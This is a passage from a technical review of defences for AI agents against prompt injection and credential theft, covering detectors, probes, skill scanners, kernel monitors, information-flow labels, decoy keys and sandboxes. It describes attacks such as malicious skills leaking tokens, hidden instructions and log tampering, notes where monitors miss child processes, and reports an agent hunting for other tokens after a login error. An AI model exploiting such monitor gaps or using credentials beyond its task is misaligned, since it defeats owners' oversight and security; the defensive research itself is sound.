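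The user's request is useful evidence that most classifiers don't receive. In the test on retrieved text, *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* reports that its context-aware detector caught about 99 percent of attacks, 10.6 percentage points more than the ProtectAI classifier, with less than half the false alarms. Liu's judges did worse than the best classifiers on the agent benchmarks, catching 54 to 78 percent of attacks. Both judges were small models, so a stronger one might do better, but it would cost more to run.

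What a judge detects depends largely on what its prompt asks. Liu's prompt asked about actions, and the Qwen judge caught 61 and 69 percent of BIPIA's two groups of code attacks but only 1 percent of the attacks that changed how the assistant answered the user's own question. That low rate matters less here because credential harvesting and host execution usually require the agent to take an action. The judge also has to read the hostile text, which may contain instructions aimed at the judge itself.

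A judge takes about a second for each item, so harnesses often use a cheaper screen to choose what it sees.

### Readings of the model's internal activations

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. Ye and colleagues used one to study roles. To screen a tool result, the agent's model reads it as usual, the software copies the activations just before the model starts its reply, and the probe converts them into a score. This adds little computation, but it requires access to the model's internals, which only the model's provider or someone running an open model has.

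Probes score well in standard tests. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROC values between 0.934 and 0.979 for probes trained on eight open models and tested on unfamiliar attacks, tasks and system prompts. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item. It doesn't measure how many harmless items a probe would flag at the threshold an operator chooses.

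Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, showed that a detector can pass such a test without examining the text. The harmless examples in the standard data come from other moments in attacked conversations, so they differ from the attacks in position and length as well as content. A classifier using only seven statistics about position and length reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, reached a similar conclusion from a case study of one model that operates a computer through its screen.

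Kale and Vishwanath then retrained their probes with better harmless examples, including the same moment in the conversation without the injection and harmless notices formatted like the attack. The table shows the median share of items flagged across six open models at the default threshold.

| Item | Standard probe, familiar applications | Retrained probe, familiar applications | Standard probe, new applications | Retrained probe, new applications |
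|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same conversation, no injection | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless notice formatted like the attack | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a human reader | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attack in plain text | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

The retrained probe is much more usable, but in new applications it missed over 40 percent of plain-text attacks at that threshold. Kale and Vishwanath also set a threshold that flagged 1 percent of normal tool outputs in the training applications. In familiar applications, the retrained probe caught 95 percent of the attacks that had fooled the agent, while the standard one caught 79 percent. Most of that gain came from a better classifier, which caught 91 percent even when trained on the old data. In new applications the two probes were nearly equal, at 82 and 80 percent.

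Better training data had a larger effect on checking time. If 1 percent of tool outputs carry attacks, the standard probe at its default threshold would send about 315,000 of every million outputs to a second check, and the retrained probe would send 74,000. At one second per check, those checks would take 88 hours with the standard probe and 21 hours with the retrained one.

A probe isn't always worth the effort, since a simple text classifier trained on the same improved data separated attacks from harmless versions of the same conversation at least as well. In new applications, the classifier caught 87 percent of successful attacks when its threshold came from each application's own traffic, compared with 74 percent for the probe. It caught only 38 percent when the threshold came from the training applications.

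Kale and Vishwanath cite Anthropic, which screens tool results with probes in many of its products, as an example of this method in use. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports a test in which an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. When Opus 5 used extended thinking, the probes reduced the share of successful attempts from 0.56 to 0.18 percent and the number of scenarios with at least one success from 13 to 4. For the older Opus 4.8 without extended thinking, the probes reduced the number of such scenarios from 38 to 26. In a smaller test of computer use, the attacker succeeded in one of 14 scenarios against Opus 5, both with and without probes. These figures measure the combined effect of the probes and the model's own resistance, so they aren't comparable with the recall figures for detectors.

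### Marking untrusted text

Marking relies on the harness's information about a passage's source. OpenClaw's boundary markers and source labels are an example, and they add only a few tokens. A label on all outside text doesn't distinguish attacks from harmless text, so it has no recall or false-alarm rate. The right measure is how much less often the agent obeys an attack when the label is present.

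A label can fail because models partly infer who is speaking from the style of the text, as Ye and colleagues found. Wang and colleagues add that outsiders can imitate role markers. OpenClaw addresses this by stripping such strings from outside text. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that OpenClaw and three similar agents put trusted and untrusted text into a shared context, where later text can override written security guidance.

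A reminder can work better when it appears only after a detector has found signs of injection. Dong and colleagues used a probe's score to decide when to insert a short passage about injection at the start of the model's reasoning. On difficult AgentDojo tasks, the attack success rate fell from 47.2 to 2.9 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6 percent to zero for Qwen3.5-27B. The passage may work better than an ordinary label beside the outside text because it becomes part of the model's reasoning.

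Source labels can help a classifier too. Sheltron, one of the detectors Liu tested, accepts a label for the type of text. Its false-alarm rate on harmless τ-bench outputs fell from 85.6 to 4.4 percent when Liu labelled them as tool results instead of "other".

### Two harmless texts, five methods

Suppose a user asks an agent to set up a project whose README says to download the project's installer, run it and add an API key to the settings file. In another session, the user asks for a summary of a security article that quotes an email telling an assistant to ignore its instructions and send its keys to an outside address. Both the README and the article are harmless. The table gives the likely results of screening them, inferred from how each method works and from the published tests.

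| Method | Setup instruction | Security article |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | Flag it for downloading and running a script | Flag the quoted phrases |
| Injection classifier | Depends on the product; Prompt-Guard-86M flagged most harmless how-to text | Probably flags it, unless its training included quoted attacks |
| Judge that sees the user's request | Passes it, because the user asked for setup | Passes it if the judge recognises the quotation |
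| Activation probe | Uncertain; even the retrained probe flagged a third of harmless instructions in familiar applications | Uncertain, because the quotation contains a real attack request |
| Marking | Labels it as repository text and leaves the decision to the agent | Labels it as web text and leaves the decision to the agent |

The judge does best on these two texts because it can compare them with the user's request. But it would also pass a malicious README with the same wording, because its inputs would be the same. If the user had asked only for a summary of the README, the judge might flag the setup steps as unrequested, even though their author wrote them for human readers.

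It makes sense for rules or a classifier to flag both texts and for the judge to decide what happens next. The article and the README can both go to the agent with a label, but the README's installer still needs a separate check because reading the README doesn't reveal what the installer does.

### Hidden text, other languages and long documents

A screen can miss an attack if it reads a different version of the text from the one the agent reads. A page's HTML may include comments and invisible passages that the rendered page doesn't show, and a skill file can hide instructions in invisible Unicode characters. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for browser agents, therefore tests detectors on three text views of each page and also counts how many attacks they find in at least one view. Scanning several views takes more computation and creates more chances of a false alarm. At a minimum,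 the screen should read exactly what the harness will send to the model.

Liu found that removing markup from harmless READMEs before screening cut PIGuard's false alarm rate from 24.6 to 5.6 percent. But markup can reveal a hidden passage, so a screen should check for hidden text before it discards the markup.

Pattern rules written in English miss the same request in another language. Probes seem less affected by a change of language, at least between English and Chinese. Dong and colleagues built a Chinese version of AgentDojo and tested Qwen3-8B on it and the English original. A probe trained only on English had an AUROC of 0.975 on English and 0.940 on Chinese. Training on both languages raised the Chinese result to 0.981 and left the English one almost unchanged, at 0.972. These results may not hold for languages the model handles poorly.

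Long documents can exceed a classifier's input limit, which was between 512 and 2,048 tokens for the models Liu tested. Most of them cut off the rest, so they would miss an instruction near the end of a long page. The alternative is to split the document into windows, score each one and use the highest score. The windows should overlap, or a boundary may split an instruction into two harmless-looking halves.

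Splitting a document into windows increases false alarms. A document of about 20,000 tokens fills 40 windows of 512 tokens. If the classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless windows and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 percent. The real figure may be lower because windows from the same document resemble one another, but a threshold chosen for short messages still suits long documents poorly.

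### Scanning skills

A skill is supposed to contain instructions, so a scanner has to check whether they fit what the skill claims to do. All 82 hidden malicious skills in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* paired a harmless cover story with a covert payload. One sent every matching query, including the user's stock tickers, portfolio identifiers and any session tokens, through an attacker-controlled proxy.

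A scan should produce four lists:

1. The skill's declared purpose, from its name and description.
2. Everything the instructions tell the agent to do, including supposed prerequisites and text in comments or invisible characters.
3. What each script reads, writes and starts.
4. Every network destination, and any code or instructions the skill fetches from it at run time.

The reviewer then looks for anything in the last three lists that the declared purpose doesn't require. A calendar skill may need the calendar service's token, but it has no reason to read SSH keys. The reviewer also compares destinations across skills. The same study found several skills from one author that had different cover stories but the same destination address, a link that scanning any single skill would have missed.

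*MalSkillBench* includes attacks in which the agent follows instructions to prepare a file that a script later uses to cause harm, so neither the instructions nor the script needs to look fully malicious alone. Scanners therefore combine several methods. Liu, Chen and colleagues searched instructions and scripts for 14 patterns, then added an analysis by GPT-5.2. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) describes Cisco's open-source scanner as combining signatures, inspection of source and compiled code, analysis of likely behaviour, and an optional language model.

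*MalSkillBench* ran 12 detection tools on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills, with uneven results. The best skill-specific tool scored 88.6 percent on F1, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. Skill-specific tools did much worse on attacks written as instructions. General-purpose tools caught many attacks only by flagging almost everything, including up to 3,979 of the 4,000 harmless skills. VirusTotal's recall changed by 66.3 percentage points depending on whether the test used only skills collected from registries, most of which came from one campaign. A vendor's recall figure therefore needs a breakdown by type of attack.

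A scan also can't list every action a skill may cause. Pirch and colleagues point out that the model chooses the tool calls at run time instead of following a sequence fixed by the skill, so the same skill can lead to different actions with another model or task.

Approval should apply only to the exact files the scanner examined. The harness can store a cryptographic hash of each file, a short value that changes if the file does, and refuse to load a changed skill until the scanner has checked it again. The new scan should compare the four lists with the previous ones, because a new destination or credential request may stand out more than it would in a first review. Hashes don't cover anything the skill downloads while running, so the owner has to block those downloads, limit them to a version someone has examined, or treat the skill as unscanned.

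## Monitoring commands, files, network traffic and credential use

Attackers can reword an instruction until screening no longer detects it, but the agent or a program it starts must still read or use a credential to steal it, or start a process to run code on the host. A monitor that records these events can catch an attack however the instruction is worded.

The classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode checks the agent's commands against the user's messages. In Anthropic's example, a file contains an instruction to send the project's secrets to an outside address. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's command to send environment variables to that address, but not the file. It can block the command because the user didn't ask for it.

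Agents read keys, download programs and contact new servers as part of ordinary work, so a single event rarely proves an attack. Defenders usually need several records and a way to tell which ones are related.

### What to record

| Record | Details to keep | Common gap |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | Full arguments, time, and whether a rule, a classifier or a person approved the call | A script can do much more than the call that started it |
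| Text the model read before the call | Source of each item: sender's identifier, web address, or file path and hash | Summaries and memory files often lose the source |
| Process tree | Program, full command, parent process, user account | Container software and schedulers start programs under a different parent |
| File access | Path, process, and whether it read or wrote | Some monitoring products don't record reads |
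| Network connections | Destination, process, amount of data sent | Encryption hides the content, and permitted sites can carry secrets |
| Credential use | The key's identifier, the action, the source address and the time | The record is with the service that accepts the key, and logging may be off |

The harness can write the first two records itself, but its log needs protection. Pirch and colleagues found that most agents keep a simple JSON log that a malicious skill or tool can overwrite. They tested OpenClaw and three similar agents, IronClaw (a security-focused rewrite), Nanobot (a deliberately small program) and NemoClaw (Nvidia's wrapper that runs OpenClaw in a container). They tampered with the log in every agent except Nanobot. A safer harness sends each entry to a separate machine, where the agent's account can add entries but can't change them. The log should identify a key without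 containing it, so that someone who reads the log can't steal the key.

Even an intact harness log is incomplete. *Agent-Warden* (2026) points out that scripts created during a task, direct calls to the operating system and background child processes can all go unrecorded in the application's trace. To see them, a monitor has to watch the kernel, the core of the operating system, which programs use to open files and network connections. On Linux, monitors often do this with eBPF, which runs small, restricted programs inside the kernel.

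Defenders then need to match file reads in the kernel's records to tool calls in the harness's log. The simplest way is for the harness to give each tool call a random identifier and pass that identifier to the process it starts, to any credential service and, where possible, to the outside service's log. Timestamps are a poor substitute on a busy machine because several agents may be reading files in the same second.

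An identifier in an environment variable gets lost when a program drops its environment, or when the agent writes a script that a scheduler runs the next day. *AgentSight* (2025) paired decrypted model traffic with system calls, but *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) says this fails when execution is delayed or moves to an unrelated process. AgentLoupe keeps a label in the kernel for each model interaction and copies it to the processes, files and connections that follow from it. If an unrelated process later opens a labelled file, the label still identifies the original interaction. The paper reports an average overhead below 8 percent. The tool has to read decrypted model traffic, so whoever controls it can also read the prompts and any secrets in them.

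### Five detection rules

Each rule below describes an event that credential theft or host execution often produces. Ordinary work can produce the same event, so a rule is useful only with a way to distinguish an attack from ordinary work.

| Alert when | Legitimate twin | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reads a secret the task doesn't need | A deployment tool reads the cloud key it deploys with | Compare the file and the reading program with the credentials assigned to the task |
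| An agent reads a secret and the same session then sends data out | The agent uses a key with the service that issued it | Check the destination, who can read what arrives there, and whether the user named it |
| The host runs something the agent has just downloaded | The agent installs a package the project requires | Check the package and version against the project's list, then watch what the program reads and contacts |
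| A process changes an instruction, memory or startup file | The agent saves a preference the owner stated | Find out which process wrote the change and what the agent had read beforehand |
| A key is active from a new place or at a new rate | The owner travels, or a scheduled job moves to a new server | Match each use at the service with a tool call on the agent's host |

The security company Elastic publishes detection rules for several of these events. One of them, *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* (2025), covers cloud credentials, SSH keys, browser password databases and shell configuration files. On Linux, it receives only file-creation events, so it would miss an agent that reads an existing key.

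An agent may read secrets its task doesn't require even when no attacker is involved. In one of Anthropic's internal cases, an agent hit a login error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. Auto mode blocks this behaviour because a token the agent finds may belong to another task. An alert on such a search is correct whether the agent was following an injected instruction or acting on its own initiative, but an investigator can tell which only by checking the text the agent read beforehand.

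When an agent sends data out after reading a secret, the destination often determines whether the transfer is a leak. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the same code upload can be routine if the repository is private and a leak if it is public, so the classifier now checks the repository's visibility before the upload runs. A list of permitted domains can't separate the two cases, because both repositories may be on GitHub.

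Elastic's rule *GenAI Process Performing Encoding/Chunking Prior to Network Activity* covers a useful intermediate step, in which an agent process encodes or compresses data before a connection. Coding agents may do this legitimately when they compress a release package before uploading it, so Elastic's claim that legitimate agents rarely do it seems optimistic. Elastic's *GenAI Process Connection to Unusual Domain* flags connections to a domain that is new for the agent on that Mac, which a research agent would trigger constantly.

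Pirch and colleagues tested the third event with a skill that downloaded extra code and immediately ran it. The attack worked on OpenClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw, and the test didn't apply to IronClaw. The rule should cover both saved files and scripts passed directly from the network into a shell, because a monitor that checks only for new files would miss those scripts. Auto mode's default exception for packages already listed in the project's manifest is a reasonable starting point for filtering out ordinary installations, although a listed package can still be compromised.

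The same three agents let a skill write directly into their memory. Legitimate updates normally go through the harness's memory function, so a write from a skill's script should trigger an alert even if the new line looks harmless. Elastic's rule *Unusual Process Modifying GenAI Configuration File* similarly flags unexpected processes that change the files controlling which MCP servers and plugins an agent loads.

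The process tree helps rank these alerts. A rule from Elastic (2026) gives its highest risk score to existing endpoint alerts whose process or direct parent is a tool such as Cursor, Claude or OpenClaw. Attackers' programs are often further down the tree, for example under a shell that the agent started, so an investigator should trace the parent processes all the way up.

Even several alerts together can be hard to interpret. In July 2026, Elastic traced two hunts to one host, where a coding agent's session included tunnels to the internet, web requests with credentials and new startup entries. Developers use the same tunnelling services to show unfinished work to colleagues. Elastic found that validation was the difficult part, because the parent process was trusted and the destinations had legitimate uses.

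The fifth rule needs records from the service that accepts the key. A single use of the key with no matching tool call is stronger evidence of misuse than a use from an unusual country, because cloud jobs change addresses often. Matching key uses to tool calls would miss an attack like the Moltbook upvote post, because the agent's own tool call uses the key.

### Labels that travel with the data

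The second rule connects two events by their order, so it can wrongly link a password an agent read in the morning to an unrelated report it sent in the afternoon. Information-flow tracking follows the data instead. It labels each item, using labels such as "untrusted" for text an outsider could have written and "secret" for a credential, and copies those labels to anything derived from the item.

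*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) states the two basic rules. Data derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted, and data derived from both public and secret data is secret. Before each tool call, the software compares the labels with a policy. Suppose the policy blocks outbound calls that carry both labels unless the recipient may read the secret:

| Step | What happens | Labels on the session |
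|---|---|---|
| 1 | The owner asks the agent to repair a failed deployment | Trusted, public |
| 2 | The agent reads a help page containing a request to post the settings "for diagnosis" | Untrusted, public |
| 3 | The agent reads a settings file that contains the database password | Untrusted, secret |
| 4 | The agent writes a short summary of the settings | Untrusted, secret |
| 5 | The agent tries to post the summary to the help site | Blocked: both labels are present and the site may not read the secret |

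Using the password to connect to the database would be allowed, because the database is a permitted recipient. The summary keeps its labels even if the model rewrites the password beyond recognition. A filter that searches outgoing text for known secrets would miss the rewritten password.

*SPA* (2026) expresses the calculation as a formula. For a step with arguments x₁ to xₙ, the effective label is

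λ_eff = pc ⊔ λ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ λ(xₙ).

λ(x) is the label of an argument, and pc is the label of the control context, which is whatever led the agent to take this step. ⊔ combines labels by keeping the strictest secrecy and the lowest trust, so one insufficiently trusted argument is enough to reject a call. The output of a model that processes untrusted text inherits the same combined label, so an attacker can't make an instruction trusted by having a model summarise it.

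*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) applies a similar check to private records. The owner or the system registers each record and lists who may receive it, and software tracks which records the agent has encountered. When the agent tries to write or share something externally, a checker compares the outgoing text with those records, so it can detect paraphrases, partial copies and coded references. The check runs at the tool call, so even an agent that an attacker has fooled can't skip it.

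The main practical difficulty is what *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls label explosion. After an agent has read one web page and one key, everything it produces may be labeled both untrusted and secret, so the labels can no longer be used to tell a leak from ordinary work. If the labels were enforced, a coding agent that has to follow outside documentation could run almost no commands.

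CaMeL and FIDES, a similar system, put untrusted results into variables that the planning model can pass to a tool without reading, so the plan stays trusted. This works well when the agent only has to move the data, but less well when the data determines what to do next. A system can also allow exceptions. Declassification releases a particular secret, and endorsement treats particular untrusted text as trusted for one purpose, perhaps because an authenticated maintainer signed it. Each exception brings back some of the risk; for example, the maintainer's account may be compromised.

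*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tries to track influence through the model, from sources such as web searches to sinks such as code execution, web requests and file writes. This could avoid labelling everything the model has seen, but it requires judging whether a passage influenced the output. That judgement can be wrong, a risk that strict labelling avoids.

### Reconstructing an attack that crosses several agents

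Labels are hard to add to software that wasn't built for them, but it is also possible to collect ordinary logs and reconstruct the flow afterwards. *Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes AScope, a system that does this for groups of agents.

In one example, an outside email contains a malicious instruction. A planning agent reads it, asks a data agent for employees' addresses, and then asks a third agent to send everyone a message. The database query, the requests between agents and the internal emails all look normal individually, so the attack is visible only in the path from the outside email to the internal ones.

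AScope matches the agents' logs with kernel records by time and by the names of the things involved, then builds a graph. The nodes are agents, processes, files and network addresses, and the edges are events such as one agent calling another or a process reading a file. A language model marks sensitive items such as credentials. Each event gets a score that depends on the type of operation and is higher for more sensitive data and untrusted destinations. AScope adds up the scores along each path and sends the highest-ranked paths to a second language model, the supervisor. The supervisor checks whether the actions fit the user's request, whether sensitive data reached an untrusted destination, and whether control passed without authorisation to something with higher privileges.

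Cai and colleagues tested this on ten staged scenarios. People had marked 72 malicious nodes and 23 complete attack paths.

| | Found | Missed | Wrongly flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 55 | 17 | 2 | 85.3% |
| Complete paths | 13 | 10 | 3 | 66.7% |

Most of the improvement came from the graph. When the same supervisor received the raw logs without it, F1 for nodes fell to 21.9 percent. Even with the graph, AScope found most pieces of the paths but reconstructed only 13 of the 23 in full, so an investigator would still have had to complete the rest by hand.

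AScope did worse when it had only the agents' logs. On 645 recorded AgentDojo sessions, it caught 284 of 288 successful attacks, as many as AlignmentCheck, an existing tool that checks whether an agent's actions match its task. But it raised false alarms on 22.7 percent of the other sessions, compared with 9.8 percent for AlignmentCheck. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the lack of system records, which makes it hard to tell an agent that only read an injection from one that obeyed it. That is a good reason to collect host data, although the ten scenarios with host data are too few to show how many false alarms it would prevent.

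AScope is also slow. It took between 52 and 197 seconds, depending on the model, to analyze a scenario with about 2,000 log entries. This is acceptable for an alert that someone reads later, but much too slow to run before every tool call. AScope can also give older events less weight when it scores a path, which would lower the score of an attacker who waits between steps.

### Attacks spread over many sessions

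*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) presents a benchmark for slow attacks, with 26 attack scenarios and 28 harmless ones. In the credential-harvesting scenario, the target is an agent that manages deployments and may act only within approved procedures. The scenario has 25 sessions with one message each. Five of the messages make up the attack, and the other 20 are ordinary work. The attacker's requests start out innocent and gradually become bolder.

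Azarafrooz compared three ways of having Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the messages. In the first, the model judged each session alone. In the second, it read the whole log in one pass. In the third, it read a memory of at most 50 messages that a simpler program had selected.

The program converts each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how far the message is from examples of the agent's permitted work. It keeps messages that are far from these examples and merges the most similar entries when the memory is full.

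| Reader | Attacks caught, of 26 | False alarms on ordinary work, of 14 | False alarms on harmless look-alikes, of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 | 3 | 9 |
| Whole log | 23 | 0 | 7 |
| Memory of 50 messages | 25 | 0 | 3 |

The harmless look-alikes included a long run of routine approvals that ends with one more request. Judging each session alone caught every attack but also flagged most of the look-alikes. The monitor that read the whole log missed three attacks even though no log filled more than 15 percent of the model's input limit, so a larger limit might not have helped. The monitor with a small memory may do better because its memory leaves out much of the harmless text around the attack.

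All three readers caught fewer attacks when a language model reworded the attack sessions to resemble authorised work. The readers that combined sessions still caught the credential-harvesting case, which the session-by-session reader missed.

These results are only a rough guide because the data are synthetic, all the readers used the same model, and Azarafrooz warns that the differences are smaller than the statistical uncertainty. The readers also saw only the messages sent to the agent. A monitor with file and credential records might connect the same sessions more directly, for example through a settings file that one session copied and another sent out.

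A language model that reviews logs also reads what the attacker wrote in them, which may include a final message claiming that the earlier sessions were an authorised drill. If the model withdraws its alarm because of that message, the benchmark counts the attack as missed. In real use, a monitor should check such a claim with someone instead of relying on the log.

### Decoy credentials

Decoy credentials, which exposed malicious model routers, can also reveal a theft from an agent's host that does not appear in the other records. A decoy should look real, have no permissions and be stored where a thief would search.

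A decoy credential's location determines how much a defender can learn from an alert. A decoy in a second cloud profile can reveal that someone copied the whole credentials file, and one in an old project's settings can reveal a search across the disk. Each location should have its own key, so the defender can tell from the alert which copy leaked. The decoy shouldn't be the default credential for any real task, or the agent will use it during normal work and set off false alerts.

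The alert can come from the service that receives the key or from a file monitor on the host. A file monitor gives an earlier warning, but backup software and virus scanners can also trigger it by reading the file. Use of the key at the service is much stronger evidence, and the service's log should include the time, the source address and the attempted action.

A hit on the decoy key proves that someone or something obtained the key and tried it, but not that a prompt injection was responsible. An infostealer could have copied the file, or a colleague could have found the key and tested it. The agent might also have tried the decoy after a login error, like the agent in Anthropic's case that searched for other tokens. If the attempt came from the agent's host, the process tree can help distinguish these causes.

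A lack of alerts from decoy keys is very weak evidence that no attack has happened. A thief may have taken only the real key, kept the decoy for later or recognised it. An attacker can also make the agent use its normal key, which doesn't require reading any other. Removing real keys from the host is a good change whether or not a decoy has triggered an alert. It is a serious risk to leave them there because there have been no alerts.

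### Short-lived keys and credential brokers

A key that expires after 15 minutes is worth much less to a thief who wants to sell it. The short lifetime also narrows an investigation, because the service should reject any later use and log the attempt. Issuing a separate key for each task also lets the issuer log which agent asked for it and why.

Key expiry does little against an automated attack that uses the key within seconds. It also fails if the agent holds a refresh token, as Okta's agent did, so the long-lived secret has to be stored where the agent can't read it.

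A credential broker is a separate program that holds the real key and runs under a different account from the agent or on a different machine. The agent sends the broker a request without a key. The broker checks which agent sent the request, where it should go and what it would do. If the policy allows it, the broker adds the key and forwards the request. The broker removes any copy of the key from the service's response before returning it to the agent. A command on the agent's host can search every file and environment variable without finding the key.

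NemoClaw runs its agent in a container without direct access to stored credentials, and a gateway outside the agent's control filters the agent's network and model traffic. In Pirch and colleagues' tests, attempts to collect credentials and to list secrets in environment variables succeeded against OpenClaw but failed against NemoClaw.

Keeping the key away from the agent doesn't stop an attacker from using the agent's authority. All four agents, including NemoClaw, sent unauthorised messages to outsiders. A broker that approves every request to the messaging service would have added the key to those messages too. The broker's policy therefore has to cover the action and the recipient as well as the service. For example, it could allow replies to existing contacts and require the owner's approval for messages to anyone new.

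The broker also solves much of the problem with the fifth detection rule. Since the broker makes every legitimate request with the key, its log should match the service's log line by line. An extra entry at the service means someone is using the key elsewhere. But the broker holds all the keys, so it needs stronger protection than the agent.

### What a sandbox contains and what it hides

A sandbox may be a container, a virtual machine or a set of operating-system rules. Pirch and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. The table groups their 16 attacks by purpose.

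| Purpose of the attacks | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach protected files, settings, prompts or credentials | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Inject tool calls or run downloaded code | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Cross between users or skills, or alter memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Send messages or fetch outside addresses | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
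| Alter logs or evade the security audit | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |

OpenClaw ran without a sandbox, while the other three used one. Its results differ greatly from theirs in the first row and much less in the others. A sandbox protects what is outside it, but not keys the owner has put inside, and it can't stop the agent from sending a message through a channel it is allowed to use. An attack can also reach the host if the agent shares a project folder with it. A command in the sandbox can change a build script or an editor task in that folder, and the developer may later run it on the host with full access.

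Sandboxes can also make an agent's activity harder to monitor. Pirch and colleagues found that an eBPF monitor attached to the agent's process could miss its child processes. When an agent starts a Docker container, the container's processes belong to a background service, so they appear under a different parent process. They extended the monitor to follow new processes and Docker commands, which worked for all the agents they tested. With a full virtual machine, a monitor on the host may record only one large process and its network traffic, so monitoring has to run inside the virtual machine as well.

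Containers are often temporary, and deleting one can remove the script, the shell history and the local logs that would show what happened. The harness should send records outside the container while it is running and preserve the container after an alert. If a vendor runs the sandbox, the customer should find out in advance which of these records the vendor keeps and will hand over.

### Blocking, asking a person, or raising an alert later

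Once a monitor flags an action, the harness can block it, ask a person to approve it, or let it proceed and raise an alert. People are poor at reviewing a long series of commands, so asking a person isn't necessarily the safest option.

In a study funded by Anthropic, 1,053 professional testers worked through a coding session with Claude Code's permission prompts. The researchers replaced one prompt with a plainly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

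The decline over a session is good evidence of approval fatigue, although the testers had less to lose than real developers working on their own machines, and Anthropic was comparing people with its own product. Anthropic's usage data fit this, since users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents. Most individual commands are harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, but the difference between the two rates suggests that people pay more attention to a few larger decisions than to dozens of small ones.

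Automatic blocking has its own errors. Auto mode first applies a quick filter, then has the model reason about whatever the filter flags. Anthropic reported these results in an earlier test:

| Test set | Quick filter only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Data theft missed, of 1,000 synthetic attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |
| Overeager actions missed, of 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |

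The second stage makes the system tolerable to use but causes it to miss more attacks. In most of the missed overeager actions that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history.

Auto mode's classifier doesn't receive the agent's explanations or tool results, so hostile text in a web page can't influence it directly. But this also means it can't always determine where a tool call's argument came from. A harness can withhold the explanations and results from the classifier and still log them for investigators, who will need them.

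| Response | Can it prevent the harm? | Main weakness | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Yes | Interrupts legitimate work and misses unfamiliar attacks | Actions that are clearly outside the task, such as sending a key to an unknown site |
| Ask a person | Yes, if the person reads the prompt | Attention falls as prompts accumulate | Rare, irreversible actions and changes to permissions |
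| Alert afterwards | Not the first action | A stolen secret is already gone | Ambiguous events, and patterns over several sessions |

An approval prompt is more useful if it includes the consequence of a command, not just the command itself. If the prompt reads "This will send a file containing your database password to a site you haven't used before", the owner can judge whether to allow it.

Some settings remove these checks. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created at least one rule that let shell commands run without a prompt. Many of those rules permitted a whole programming language, which in effect permits any command. Auto mode suspends such broad rules while it is active. Elastic's *GenAI CLI Started with Unsafe Permission Bypass* raises an alert when someone starts an agent with its approval prompts switched off.

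Repeated blocked actions are a warning sign, because a manipulated agent may keep looking for another route. Auto mode stops and asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the process if no user is there to answer. An alert sent after the event also needs to trigger an automatic response, such as revoking the key and pausing the agent's scheduled jobs, because the next job may run before anyone reads the alert.

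## Measuring a detector and setting its alarm threshold

A detector that catches nearly every attack can still be useless if it also stops a lot of ordinary work, or if attacks are so rare that almost every alarm is false. Published tests often make these problems hard to see. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviews eleven evaluations of detectors that examine agents' tool calls. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16 and 86 percent of the test items, and no evaluation varied that share. The share is probably far lower for agents in real use.

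### Building the test

A tester should begin by defining the event to catch, precisely enough that two people would label the same case the same way. "The agent sends a credential to someone its principal hasn't approved" is a much better definition than "prompt injection", which is too vague because a security article that quotes an attack also contains one. Azarafrooz wrote a short policy for each of seven kinds of agent and counted only breaches of that policy as violations. For example, a customer support agent may answer questions about orders but may not share credentials.

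The definition also needs a unit, such as one tool call, one session or one complete attack. The choice affects the score. For example, Cai and colleagues' system, AScope, did much better on individual nodes than on complete attack paths.

Each attack needs a harmless case that closely resembles it. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks for *Shall We Approve?* in which a user asks a coding agent to run a project's tool, and the tool also deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a "safe twin" with the same request and command but harmless code inside the tool, so blocking the twin is always a mistake. An AI approver that saw only the conversation and the command blocked 61.8 percent of the twins, so it would have looked much better than it was if tested without them. When it also received a report of what the command had done in a sandboxed trial run, it blocked 1.0 percent.

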